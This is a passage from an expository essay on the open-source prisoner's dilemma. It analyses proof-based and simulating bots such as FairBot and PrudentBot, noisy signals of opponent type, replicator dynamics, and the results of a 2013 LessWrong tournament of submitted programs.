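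FairBots that search in PA+1 call for a DefectBot test in PA+2, and a longer search in a weaker system is probably a poor substitute. Pudlák conjectures that if one theory proves a weaker theory's consistency, then the weaker theory's shortest proofs that the stronger one has no proof of a contradiction of length up to n grow faster than any polynomial in n. Proving this conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP.

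### WaitFairBot

Even with unlimited searches and stronger axioms, PrudentBot can't cooperate with all of the slower FairBots mentioned earlier. Barasz and colleagues call these WaitFairBots, and WaitFairBot_K is the one that relies on PA+K.

The round-by-round calculation shows why. WaitFairBot_K plays D in rounds 0 to K against every opponent. It plays C in a later round only if the opponent has played C in every round from K up to that point. Here is the calculation for K = 1:

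| Program and opponent | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against WaitFairBot₁ | C | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot₁ against FairBot | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot using PA+2 against WaitFairBot₁ | C | C | C | C |
| WaitFairBot₁ against FairBot using PA+2 | D | D | C | C |

An ordinary FairBot counts WaitFairBot₁'s defection in round 0 and settles on D. A FairBot that searches in PA+2 ignores rounds 0 and 1, so it is still playing C when WaitFairBot₁ starts to cooperate.

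The same thing happens with larger K. Up to round K, WaitFairBot_K plays the same as DefectBot. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on D by some round n, so if K is greater than n, the agent also settles on D against WaitFairBot_K.

WaitFairBots don't affect the choice between the ordinary FairBot and PrudentBot, since both score 0 against them. Players also have little reason to submit a WaitFairBot. Two copies of WaitFairBot_K defect against each other, because each has played D in round K. In a population of CooperateBots, DefectBots and ordinary FairBots, WaitFairBot_K scores 2c, less than DefectBot's 3c.

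### A FairBot that simulates its opponent

Conditional cooperation doesn't have to involve proof search. Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot simulates its opponent, and avoids the endless loop that worried Howard by occasionally cooperating without looking:

```
SimulatingFairBot(opponent):  with probability ε, return C
                              otherwise, run opponent(SimulatingFairBot) and copy its action
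```

When two copies meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has probability ε of stopping and returning C. Eventually one does, and every program above it copies that C, so both players cooperate with certainty. On average, the chain contains 1/ε programs, or 100 if ε = 0.01.

This program doesn't exploit CooperateBot. The simulation returns C, so the program cooperates and scores 2. It is slightly exploitable by DefectBot, because it cooperates with probability ε, for an expected payoff of −ε. It and FairBot both cooperate with each other, so its expected score in the original population is 2c − εd + 2f. With ε = 0.01 and d = 0.3, that is only 0.003 less than FairBot's.

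With a smaller ε, the program loses less to DefectBots but the chain of simulations is longer. If ε is above two thirds, defecting against the program becomes profitable, because a defector gets 3 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, which averages more than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

Oesterheld proves that the simulating program cooperates with three proof-based programs:

- **FairBot.** If PA proves that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program copies it. Together these give the circular condition in Löb's theorem, so both cooperate.
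- **CIMCIC.** This program, from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. The simulating program's code makes that implication true, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.
- **A modified PrudentBot.** The original PrudentBot requires certain defection against DefectBot, but the simulating program cooperates there with probability ε. The original therefore defects and gets 3ε on average. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is no higher than 1 − ε, both programs cooperate.

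The modified PrudentBot doesn't need PA+1 to test this opponent. Running DefectBot, which immediately returns D, is enough to determine what the simulating program does against it. The proof doesn't have to show that a search failed, so even a limited PrudentBot that uses PA and one budget for both tests can complete the test. If all the FairBots in the second mix were simulating ones, this PrudentBot would score 1.6 and a proof-based FairBot 1.4, whatever the answer to the consistency problem.

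Simulation doesn't always save time, because against a proof-based opponent, the simulating program usually has to run the opponent's entire proof search before it can copy the result. Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less computation than proving things about the opponent's code. Critch and colleagues reply that proof search can be faster if it starts with the proofs most likely to settle the match.

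## Choosing when the opponent's type is uncertain

Once PrudentBot has read an opponent's code, its move doesn't depend on how common each type of opponent is in the population. A program that can't read code reliably has to guess its opponent's type, and that guess should account for how common each type is.

UncertainBot is an extreme case because it knows the odds but nothing about the particular opponent. Gauthier thought of people as "translucent", meaning that others can see their intentions imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the intentions of firms and countries may be easier to see than those of individuals, because firms and countries may have to deliberate in public.

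Suppose the population consists of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and conditional cooperators, and a program receives a signal of its opponent's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and indicates each of the two wrong types 5% of the time. Let x be the share of conditional cooperators. When the signal is "conditional cooperator", by Bayes' rule, the odds that it is right are 0.9x to 0.05(1 − x).

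| Share of conditional cooperators | Probability that the signal "conditional cooperator" is true |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 67% |
| One third | 90% |
| 50% | 95% |

The same signal can therefore justify cooperating in one population and defecting in another.

How sure the program needs to be depends on the payoffs. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, derive a simple condition in a model meant to explain why people cooperate in one-shot experiments. A player who intends to cooperate considers defecting instead. The other player may notice the change of plan, and would then defect too. Cooperating is rational if and only if

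chance of being noticed × chance that the other player cooperates × benefit ≥ cost,

where the cost is what a cooperator gives up and the benefit is what the other player receives. With the standard payoffs, the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3, so the two chances multiplied together must come to at least one third. If the chance of being noticed is below one third, cooperating never pays, even when everyone else cooperates.

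### Topper's experiment

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates a population whose members judge their opponents by the 90% signal. The population starts with equal numbers of Cooperators, Defectors and FDT agents. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, so an FDT agent assumes that any other FDT agent with the same signal will do as it does. The Defectors represent followers of causal decision theory, who reason that their action can't change a signal they have already sent.

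The payoffs are T = 10, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 1. Whichever move the opponent makes, cooperating instead of defecting lowers the player's own payoff by 3 and raises the opponent's by 6.

An FDT agent combines the signal with the population's shares, then compares the expected payoffs of the two actions. Topper works through the case where the signal is "FDT", and the other two follow in the same way:

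| Signal received | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | 6.16 | 4.30 | C |
| Cooperator | 6.69 | 9.67 | D |
| Defector | 1.59 | 4.57 | D |

FDT agents therefore try to exploit Cooperators, as PrudentBot does. These are the average payoffs in the first generation:

| | Against Defectors | Against Cooperators | Against FDT agents | Overall |
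|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than Defectors against the first two types because they sometimes cooperate by mistake. They more than make up for this in matches with each other.

Topper ran the simulation with 10,000 agents for 750 generations, each with 100 rounds of random pairings. After each generation, the simulation copied 1% of the agents and removed 1%, with high scorers more likely to be copied and low scorers more likely to be removed. It also gave 0.1% a random type. The FDT agents came to dominate. They also did well in six more runs in which the payoffs were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000.

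FDT agents can lose their advantage when the signal is less accurate. In runs of 2,000 generations, they always defected when the signal's accuracy was 60% or lower, so they spread no faster than Defectors. At about 65% accuracy, they eventually took over.

Topper calls the exact figure an artifact of the chosen parameters, but the decision rule accounts for it. An FDT agent that receives the signal "FDT" pays 3 to cooperate. Its choice brings in 6 if the opponent is an FDT agent that has also received the signal "FDT". Cooperating therefore pays when

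probability that the signal is true × accuracy of the signal > 1/2.

This has the same form as Capraro and Halpern's condition. With three equally common types, it requires an accuracy of about 71%. Cooperators score badly, however, and soon become rare. If only Defectors and FDT agents remain, in equal numbers, the signal "FDT" is more likely to be true, and an accuracy of about 64% is enough. At 65% accuracy, FDT agents should therefore defect at first and switch to cooperating once most of the Cooperators have gone.

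Topper also started a population with a large majority of Defectors. FDT agents still won within 1,500 generations, though only with the help of random mutations. Topper reports that the FDT agents began cooperating with each other when the two types were about equally common. This fits a 65% signal, with which the rule recommends cooperating once FDT agents make up about 47% of such a population. With a 90% signal the figure is only about 6.5%, so this run may have used a weaker signal than the first one.

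Topper concludes that FDT agents can do better than Defectors but never worse, because they cooperate only when they expect to gain. This conclusion depends on the agents knowing the true shares and the signal's true accuracy, as they do in the simulation.

### The 90% signal with the standard payoffs

Now suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, and every conditional cooperator cooperates only on the signal "conditional cooperator". When two of them meet, there are four possibilities:

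| What happens | Probability | Payoff to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Both read the other correctly | 81% | 2 |
| Only the first player misreads | 9% | 3 |
| Only the second player misreads | 9% | −1 |
| Both misread | 1% | 0 |

The average is 1.80. Against either of the other types, a conditional cooperator mistakenly cooperates in 5% of matches. Each mistake lowers its payoff by one unit, so it averages 0.05 less per match than it would by defecting.

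If all the conditional cooperators switched to defecting against everyone, they would save that 0.05 but get 0 from each other. The policy of cooperating on the signal is therefore better when

1.80x > 0.05(1 − x),

which means that x must be above about 2.7%. In a population with 20% unconditional cooperators, 30% defectors and 50% conditional cooperators, the policy scores 1.475 and universal defection scores 0.6. PrudentBot, reading code perfectly, scored 1.6 against the corresponding mix.

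The required share rises as the signal gets worse, assuming that the two wrong types remain equally likely:

| Accuracy of the signal | Share of conditional cooperators needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% |
| 75% | 7.7% |
| 60% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 20% |
| One third (no information) | 33.3% |

An agent using Topper's decision rule would be a little more reluctant to cooperate, and with a 90% signal would do so only once x reached about 3.2%. Under this rule, the agent weighs cooperation only after seeing the signal "conditional cooperator", so the calculation leaves out one benefit of the policy. An agent that misreads a conditional cooperator and defects still gets 3 if the opponent has read the agent correctly.

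With a signal this good, misjudging the population shares lowers the payoff only a little. If conditional cooperators make up 1% of the population but believe their share is 10%, they will cooperate on the signal when they should defect, and lose about 0.03 per match.

### Why the whole type has to switch together

The 2.7% figure assumes that all conditional cooperators adopt the policy together. If only one of them starts defecting against everyone, and it still looks like a conditional cooperator, the others cooperate with it 90% of the time, so it gets 2.70 from each of them instead of 1.80. Its payoff against everyone else also rises by 0.05. Defecting is then better for it whatever the population shares are, as in the original game.

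Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each player can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent observes, program equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game, which here means mutual defection. In one example, a player can test the opponent's program only on certain inputs. The program can behave well on those inputs and defect on any others, so testing deters defection only if the real match looks like a test.

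Topper's agents avoid the problem because they all run the same decision procedure, so one can't switch without the others switching too. Cooperation can also survive if the signal depends on the policy itself. A program that always defects then looks like a defector, so conditional cooperators cooperate with it only 5% of the time. Its expected payoff against each of them is 0.15 instead of 1.80.

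In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) repairs Gauthier's argument for conditional cooperation to allow for accidental exploitation, but maintains that even then it can be said to apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If so, the argument doesn't show that conditional cooperation is rational when everyone is choosing a strategy.

This matters less to a player who submits one program to a fixed population, because the opponents' code is already written and they really are rule-followers. If the signal depends on the policy, such a player gains 1.65 per match with conditional cooperators by joining them instead of always defecting, and loses 0.05 per match with everyone else. The threshold becomes about 2.9%, almost unchanged.

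### Mistaking a conditional cooperator for an unconditional one

When PrudentBot could read its opponent's source code exactly, it could exploit CooperateBots without risking its cooperation with FairBots. A noisy signal puts that cooperation at risk. Five of every hundred conditional cooperators look like unconditional ones, so a program that exploits every opponent that looks unconditional will also defect against those five.

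Suppose the conditional cooperators considered cooperating on the signal "unconditional cooperator" as well:

| Opponent | Average payoff if they defect on that signal | Average payoff if they cooperate on it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2.95 | 2.05 |
| Unconditional defector | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Conditional cooperator | 1.80 | 1.90 |

When a conditional cooperator mistakenly defects against another, it gains one extra unit and its opponent loses three. Conditional cooperators make this mistake against each other equally often, so on average each loses two units for every such mistake it makes. Correctly exploiting an unconditional cooperator gains only one unit.

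With shares c and d for the unconditional cooperators and defectors, defecting on the signal is better when

0.90c + 0.05d > 0.10x.

If there are no defectors, exploiting scores higher than cooperating unless conditional cooperators outnumber unconditional ones by more than nine to one. With c = 0.2, d = 0.3 and x = 0.5, exploiting scores 1.475 and cooperating scores 1.33. With c = 0.02, d = 0.08 and x = 0.9, exploiting scores about 1.68 and cooperating about 1.74.

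The loss is more direct if the opponent is a FairBot that can prove the program will misclassify it as a CooperateBot. The FairBot then also defects, and the program gets 0 instead of 2. Exploiting a real CooperateBot still gains one unit, so the ratio is still nine to one.

This waste occurs in Topper's simulation. Even when the whole population consists of FDT agents, and they know it, they defect whenever the signal indicates another type. They average 6.70 against each other when they could have had 7. Topper acknowledges this flaw and suggests that agents who reach the same probability estimate should act alike, whatever signal led them to it.

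### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues study a more general kind of uncertainty, which they call partial transparency. Each program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to every program in a fixed library, rather than its opponent's code or type. The actual opponent determines this belief, which gives the most weight to programs that resemble that opponent.

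Each program applies its usual rule to every candidate opponent in its belief and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. For example, suppose a limited FairBot believes that its opponent is a FairBot with probability 0.5, a CooperateBot with probability 0.3 and a DefectBot with probability 0.2. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.8. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.8 or lower and defects if it is higher. This rule makes FairBot exploitable, because it might cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be a DefectBot.

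The experiment uses the standard payoffs and a library of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot and a limited FairBot, but not PrudentBot. The researchers measure transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average, starting from equal probabilities. At 0 the signal reveals nothing, and at 1 it identifies the opponent. They compare resemblance in behavior, measured by how often two programs act differently against the same opponents, with resemblance in code, measured by how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's.

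For each level of caution, they looked for the lowest transparency at which some equilibrium has both players cooperating for certain:

| Caution | Lowest transparency, comparing behaviour | Lowest transparency, comparing code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty. A transparency of 0.14 leaves about as much uncertainty as six equally likely programs, and 0.48 leaves about as much as three. Moderately cautious programs can therefore sustain cooperation without knowing much about each other. At caution 1, a FairBot defects if there is any chance that its opponent is a DefectBot. In this model, that chance is zero only when transparency is complete.

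Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so reaching the threshold makes full cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In simulations where successful programs multiply, though, every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that no proof of a failed search fits within the proof budget. If such proofs do fit, cautious programs can sustain full cooperation in some ranges of low transparency but not in the ranges just above them, so there is no single threshold.

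The belief a program receives about a given opponent does not depend on how common DefectBots or other programs are in the population. The program's caution is also fixed in advance rather than derived from the payoffs. Duclaux and colleagues note that equal starting probabilities may be inappropriate when some programs are known to be more common, and that their measure of transparency can use the actual frequencies instead.

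A player who knew the shares could use Bayes' rule to include them in the belief and then calculate the right caution. Suppose the program normally cooperates only with opponents that would answer a defection with a defection. With the standard payoffs, cooperating gains two units against such an opponent and loses one against any other, so the caution should be one third. Every level in the table is higher, so these programs would pass up some cooperation that was worth the risk.

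## How the mix changes when successful programs multiply

A player who knows the population's shares can choose a program to suit them, but the shares may not last. If a contest runs every year, entrants will probably copy whatever scored well the year before. The standard model of this process, according to García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, is the replicator equation:

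rate of change of a program's share = its share × (its expected score − the population's average score)

Each program meets opponents drawn at random from the whole population, including its own copies. The equation assumes an infinitely large population, so chance has no effect, and a program that was absent at the start never appears.

When we compare two programs, the average cancels out, so the ratio of their shares grows at a rate equal to the difference between their scores. Most of the results below depend only on this fact.

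### CooperateBots and DefectBots die out

Let p be the share of PrudentBots, so that c, d, f and p add up to 1. With unlimited proof searches and the standard payoffs, the match results from Barasz and colleagues give these scores:

| Program | Expected score | PrudentBot's lead over it |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2c − d + 2f − p | c + d + 3p |
| DefectBot | 3c | 2f + 2p |
| FairBot | 2c + 2f + 2p | c |
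| PrudentBot | 3c + 2f + 2p | |

No program ever outscores PrudentBot here, so PrudentBot's share of the population, p, never falls. PrudentBot leads CooperateBot by at least 3p and DefectBot by at least 2p, so neither lead can shrink to zero. The shares of CooperateBots and DefectBots therefore fall towards zero, at least exponentially fast in the long run.

DefectBots may spread at first. If the CooperateBot share c is 0.7 and each of the other shares is 0.1, DefectBot scores 2.1 against an average of 1.62. But all of DefectBot's points come from CooperateBots, so its score falls as they disappear.

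FairBots survive. PrudentBot's lead over FairBot is only c, which vanishes along with the CooperateBots. Once they and the DefectBots have gone, every remaining match is mutual cooperation, and both surviving programs score 2. Here is what happens when all four start with equal shares (in one unit of time, a program that stays one point above average multiplies its share by about 2.7):

| | Start | Time 1 | Time 2 | End |
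|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBots | 25% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| DefectBots | 25% | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| FairBots | 25% | 35% | 42% | 44% |
| PrudentBots | 25% | 42% | 53% | 56% |

### CooperateBots among FairBots

Without PrudentBots, the population contains only FairBots and CooperateBots. They all cooperate and score 2, so any mix of the two stays the same under the replicator equation.

A few DefectBots entering this population would score 3c. They spread if this is more than 2, that is, if CooperateBots make up more than two thirds of the population. With other payoffs the threshold is (R − P)/(T − P), which is one half for Philipps's values and three eighths for those in the UncertainBot example.

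A population made up entirely of FairBots is well below the limit, but nothing keeps it there. In a finite population, some programs leave more copies than others by chance. CooperateBots score the same as FairBots, so their share can drift upwards without lowering any FairBot's score.

Suppose each step copies one random program and deletes another. The CooperateBots' share is then as likely to rise as to fall, so on average it stays where it started. If it starts at x and eventually reaches either zero or two thirds, the chance of reaching two thirds must be 1.5x. A single CooperateBot in a population of 100 has only about a 1 in 67 chance of growing to 67 copies before its line dies out, but new CooperateBots can keep appearing.

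What DefectBots do next depends on how many FairBots are left. In a population of only CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots, FairBot's lead over the average works out as 2fd. This is never negative, so the equation always brings FairBots back. (We can trace the whole course, because 1/f + 2 ln(f/c) stays constant.)

| Mix when a few DefectBots enter | Largest share DefectBots reach | Final mix |
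|---|---|---|
| 80% CooperateBots, 20% FairBots | 18% | 45% CooperateBots, 55% FairBots |
| 95% CooperateBots, 5% FairBots | 89% | Over 99% FairBots |

In the second case, the average score drops from 2 to about 0.04 before cooperation recovers. A small population might not recover, because it could lose its last FairBots by chance while DefectBots are common. If CooperateBots have already replaced every FairBot, nothing in the population can stop the DefectBots from spreading.

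### How PrudentBots stop the drift

A PrudentBot that enters a mix of FairBots and CooperateBots scores 3c + 2f, or 2 + c, while the residents score 2, so it starts to spread if the mix contains any CooperateBots. DefectBot leads the residents by 3c − 2, which is less than PrudentBot's lead of c whenever the mix contains a FairBot. When c is 0.8, for example, PrudentBot leads by 0.8 and DefectBot by 0.4.

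If PrudentBots already make up a fraction p of the population, CooperateBots score 2 − 3p. Even when p is only a tenth, they score 1.7, and their share of the population can no longer drift freely. By exploiting CooperateBots, PrudentBots remove the opponents that DefectBots would need to spread.

But the protection can lapse, because FairBots and PrudentBots tie once the CooperateBots have gone, and chance can then remove the PrudentBots too. The remaining FairBots are open to drift again until someone submits another PrudentBot. García and Traulsen make a similar point about biological models, where a trait that is rare, or absent at the end, may still have influenced how the population evolved.

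### The same weakness in tit for tat

Biologists found this problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma decades ago. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the opponent's previous move. Like FairBot, it cooperates with unconditional cooperators and scores the same as they do when no one defects. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, describe how unconditional cooperators drift into a tit-for-tat population until defectors can invade. They credit Selten and Hammerstein (1984) and Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) with showing that tit for tat isn't evolutionarily stable.

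The same three researchers had studied the resulting cycle two years earlier in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005). The finite populations in that paper go from defectors to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperators and back to defectors, but they can spend nearly all their time at the tit-for-tat stage.

Tit for tat does much worse in the 2007 model, which adds occasional mistaken moves. A large population with rare mutations settles on tit for tat when the only alternative is defection, but settles on defection when unconditional cooperators are added.

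Mistakes hurt tit for tat because one accidental defection sets off a long series of retaliations. With the standard payoffs, two tit for tat players average only 1 per round over the long run, while an unconditional cooperator still gets nearly 2 against tit for tat. Selection then favours the cooperators, so they can spread without drift. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) finds the same order of invasion in a population of 100. FairBots are less vulnerable because they play only once and can't get stuck retaliating, so CooperateBots gain ground on them only by luck.

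Win-stay, lose-shift is the repeated-game strategy closest to PrudentBot. It repeats its last move after getting T or R and changes it after getting P or S. If two players use it and one defects by mistake, that player gets T and keeps defecting, while the other gets S and switches to defecting. Both then get P, so both return to cooperation. Against an unconditional cooperator, a win-stay, lose-shift player who defects by mistake gets T and keeps defecting until another mistake occurs.

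Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, identified this exploitation as one of the strategy's two advantages, along with its ability to correct mistakes. Exploiting unconditional cooperators keeps them from becoming common, which would let defectors spread. Imhof and colleagues' 2007 model includes a case with the standard payoffs, all four strategies and a population of 10,000. In that case, the long-run share of win-stay, lose-shift was 100% to two decimal places. When they halved the benefit of receiving cooperation from 3 to 1.5, defectors had 97%.

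PrudentBot doesn't need such a large benefit, because it never cooperates with a defector. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates with a constant defector every second round and has to make up the lost points elsewhere. PrudentBot also gets 3 points from every CooperateBot, whereas win-stay, lose-shift averages 2.5 per round from unconditional cooperators.

García and Traulsen point out that the 2005 model reduced tit for tat's payoff because it is more complex. A similar deduction might be reasonable for proof search. Suppose running FairBot takes 0.1 off its payoff per match and running PrudentBot takes off 0.15. In a population without DefectBots, CooperateBots then outscore FairBots whenever p is below one thirtieth, so they spread even without luck. PrudentBots outscore FairBots only while c is above 0.05. The population would have settled without these deductions, but with them it moves from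 FairBots to CooperateBots to PrudentBots and back to FairBots, in swings that grow wider.

### Eight programs from 1,000 starting mixes

Duclaux and colleagues applied the replicator equation to a library of eight programs that can read each other's full code. Seven have appeared already: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, DBot and a limited FairBot. The eighth, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The researchers drew 1,000 starting mixes at random, with every possible mix equally likely, and followed each until it settled.

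All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, with these survivors:

| Surviving programs | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, limited FairBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| Limited FairBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| Limited FairBot alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and limited FairBot | 7 |

Universal defection and a partly cooperative mix of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot are also equilibria of this library, but no run ended at either.

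The limited FairBot survived every time, with a final share between 15% and 100%. The three surviving programs all cooperate with one another and score 2, so the equation doesn't favour any of them. But without FairBots, other programs could invade. If c and t are the shares of CooperateBots and TitForTatBots, DefectBot scores 3c, which again limits CooperateBots to two thirds of the population. OBot scores 2c + 3t, because it cooperates with CooperateBots, exploits TitForTatBots and gets nothing from FairBots. To keep this at or below 2, there can be at most two TitForTatBots for every FairBot. Together, the two limits mean that FairBots must make up at least a ninth of the population.

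These end states would be less stable in a finite population. Chance could push c above two thirds, allowing DefectBots to invade, or push t above 2f, allowing OBots to invade.

Another version included two troll programs. One cooperates with everything except the exact text of the limited FairBot, and the other with everything except the exact text of CupodBot. The share of runs that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. DefectBot earns 3 points per match against the troll that targets FairBot, while FairBot earns none, so this troll can help DefectBots spread until FairBots are extremely rare.

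Of the 25 remaining runs, 23 were still at full defection after a billion units of time. A rare FairBot among DefectBots and OBots scores only when it meets another FairBot, so its expected score is 2f, where f is the FairBots' share of the population. FairBots that start at one in a billion therefore need about 500 million units of time to become common. The equation allows shares this small, but in a contest with a thousand entries the FairBots would have died out.

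Adding two more proof-based programs to the ten brought full cooperation back to 100%. One of them, CIMCIC, behaves like the limited FairBot against all eight original programs but has different source code, so FairBot's troll doesn't recognise it. Having this second version of a conditional cooperator was enough to make up for the troll's attack on FairBot.

All these runs assume that no proof of a failed search fits the proof budget. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite for the original eight programs, 95.9% of runs reached full cooperation, and the rest were still at full defection when the simulation stopped.

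None of these libraries included PrudentBot, so the simulations can't show whether it would have replaced any of the survivors. García and Traulsen warn that modellers usually pick strategies by hand and that the choice can change the result. In their example, a model with only unconditional cooperators, defectors and tit for tat produces more cooperation than one with every strategy that uses the opponent's last move.

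Letting entrants write new code is another way to avoid a fixed list. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write and revise programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. In head-to-head play, programs from this last group didn't score much more than their opponents.

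### Whether PrudentBot could enter the end states

The payoffs alone determine how well a newly arrived PrudentBot would do. It gets 3 from a CooperateBot and 0 from a TitForTatBot. It and a limited FairBot cooperate if PrudentBot runs its DefectBot test in PA+1 and the budgets are large enough. PrudentBot then scores 3c + 2f, or 2 + c − 2t. If PrudentBot instead uses one proof system and one budget for both tests, then under the assumption behind the 1,000 runs it defects against FairBot and scores 3c, the same as DefectBot.

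| End state | PrudentBot, if it cooperates with FairBot | PrudentBot, if it doesn't | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% CooperateBots, 33% FairBots | 2.67 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 40% CooperateBots, 50% FairBots, 10% TitForTatBots | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 20% CooperateBots, 60% FairBots, 20% TitForTatBots | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 100% FairBots | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2 |

The version that doesn't cooperate with FairBot can't spread in any of the end states, because c is never above two thirds, the value at which that version ties.

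The version that cooperates can spread when c is more than 2t. This condition holds in the seven runs that ended with only CooperateBots and FairBots, and fails in the 30 that ended with FairBots and TitForTatBots. In the eight that ended with FairBots alone, PrudentBot would tie. The condition may or may not hold in the other 955 runs, because the paper reports which programs survived but not their shares in each run. Of all the mixes that satisfy the two limits, 36% have c above 2t, but the runs may not be spread evenly across those mixes.

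### How long the gain from exploitation lasts

As PrudentBots' share of the population, p, grows, FairBots still score 2, but CooperateBots score only 2 − 3p and TitForTatBots 2 − 2p. Both therefore become less common, CooperateBots faster than TitForTatBots. PrudentBot's lead over FairBot is c − 2t, where c and t are the shares of CooperateBots and TitForTatBots, so the lead can turn negative.

We can add up PrudentBot's gains and losses over the whole decline. Relative to FairBots, CooperateBots bring a gain of c and decline at rate 3p, so their total contribution is proportional to c/3. TitForTatBots cause a loss of 2t and decline at rate 2p, for a total proportional to t. PrudentBots that start from a very small share therefore last only if c is at least 3t. Here are three examples:

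| Mix when a few PrudentBots enter | PrudentBot's first score | Final mix |
|---|---|---|
| 67% CooperateBots, 33% FairBots | 2.67 | 60% FairBots, 40% PrudentBots |
| 60% CooperateBots, 30% FairBots, 10% TitForTatBots | 2.4 | 75% FairBots, 25% PrudentBots |
| 50% CooperateBots, 30% FairBots, 20% TitForTatBots | 2.1 | 19% CooperateBots, 67% FairBots, 14% TitForTatBots |

In the last example, PrudentBots never make up more than 1.5% of the population and eventually disappear. By then they have cut the CooperateBots from 50% to 19%, mostly to the benefit of the FairBots.

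PrudentBots do better when more of them arrive, because they also cooperate with one another. In a population with no CooperateBots, PrudentBots outlast the TitForTatBots if they outnumber them at the start.

In the first two examples, PrudentBot gains temporarily from exploiting CooperateBots and has no lasting loss. Its score falls back to 2 when the CooperateBots have gone, but a FairBot would have scored 2 all along. DefectBot gets all its points from CooperateBots, so it scores 0 without them.

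For a single match, the choice between FairBot and a PrudentBot that cooperates with it still depends on the earlier threshold of two CooperateBots for every TitForTatBot. A small group of PrudentBots can survive in the long run only if there are at least three CooperateBots for every TitForTatBot.

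## What tournaments of submitted programs have shown

The population shares used so far were invented for the examples, but contests show what people submit. In 2013, Alex Mennen, a member of the online forum LessWrong, invited readers to enter programs for the one-shot open-source prisoner's dilemma. The rules appear in *Prisoner's dilemma with visible source code*, where entrants also discussed tactics before the deadline.

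Each person could submit one program, written in Scheme, which played one round against every other entry. The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so defecting against a CooperateBot earned one point more than cooperating with it, and mutual defection earned each program one point less than mutual cooperation.

A program had ten seconds to return C or D. If it ran out of time, crashed or returned anything else, its player scored as if the program had cooperated, and the opponent scored as if the program had defected. A program that failed against a defector therefore scored 0 instead of the 1 point it would have earned by defecting. The highest scorer won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

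*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* gives the scores of all 21 entries. A commenter later reran the contest 100 times and posted the averages. The table uses the entrants' forum names.

| Program | Contest score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy: random, defects 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| rpglover64: random, defects half the time | 38 | 32.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT: random, defects half the time | 36 | 32.5 |
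| itaibn: random, with the randomness disguised | 34 | 28.4 |
| BloodyShrimp: simulates the opponent and usually copies it | 34 | 34.4 |
| selbram: in practice, defects against everyone | 34 | 36.2 |
| Quinn: cooperates only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
| Three CooperateBots | 28, 26 and 24 | 26.1 each |
| The other eleven | 20 to 33 | 24.2 to 32.9 |

If every entry had cooperated, each would have scored 40, one point more than the winner did. The average score was 29.4, or about 1.5 points per match.

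### How the random programs won

The top three programs all ignored the opponent's code. Sy's program happened to defect against 19 of its 20 opponents, so it played almost exactly like DefectBot. It earned 30 points in total from the ten of those opponents that cooperated, and one point from each of the other nine. It cooperated only with selbram's program, which defected.

Luck decided the order at the top. All four random programs scored between 3.5 and 6 points above their averages. The three CooperateBots were identical, but the best finished four points above the worst. In the reruns, Quinn's program came first on average, selbram's second and Sy's third.

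Oesterheld points out in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that a prize for first place alone also makes high-risk strategies more attractive than their expected scores would justify.

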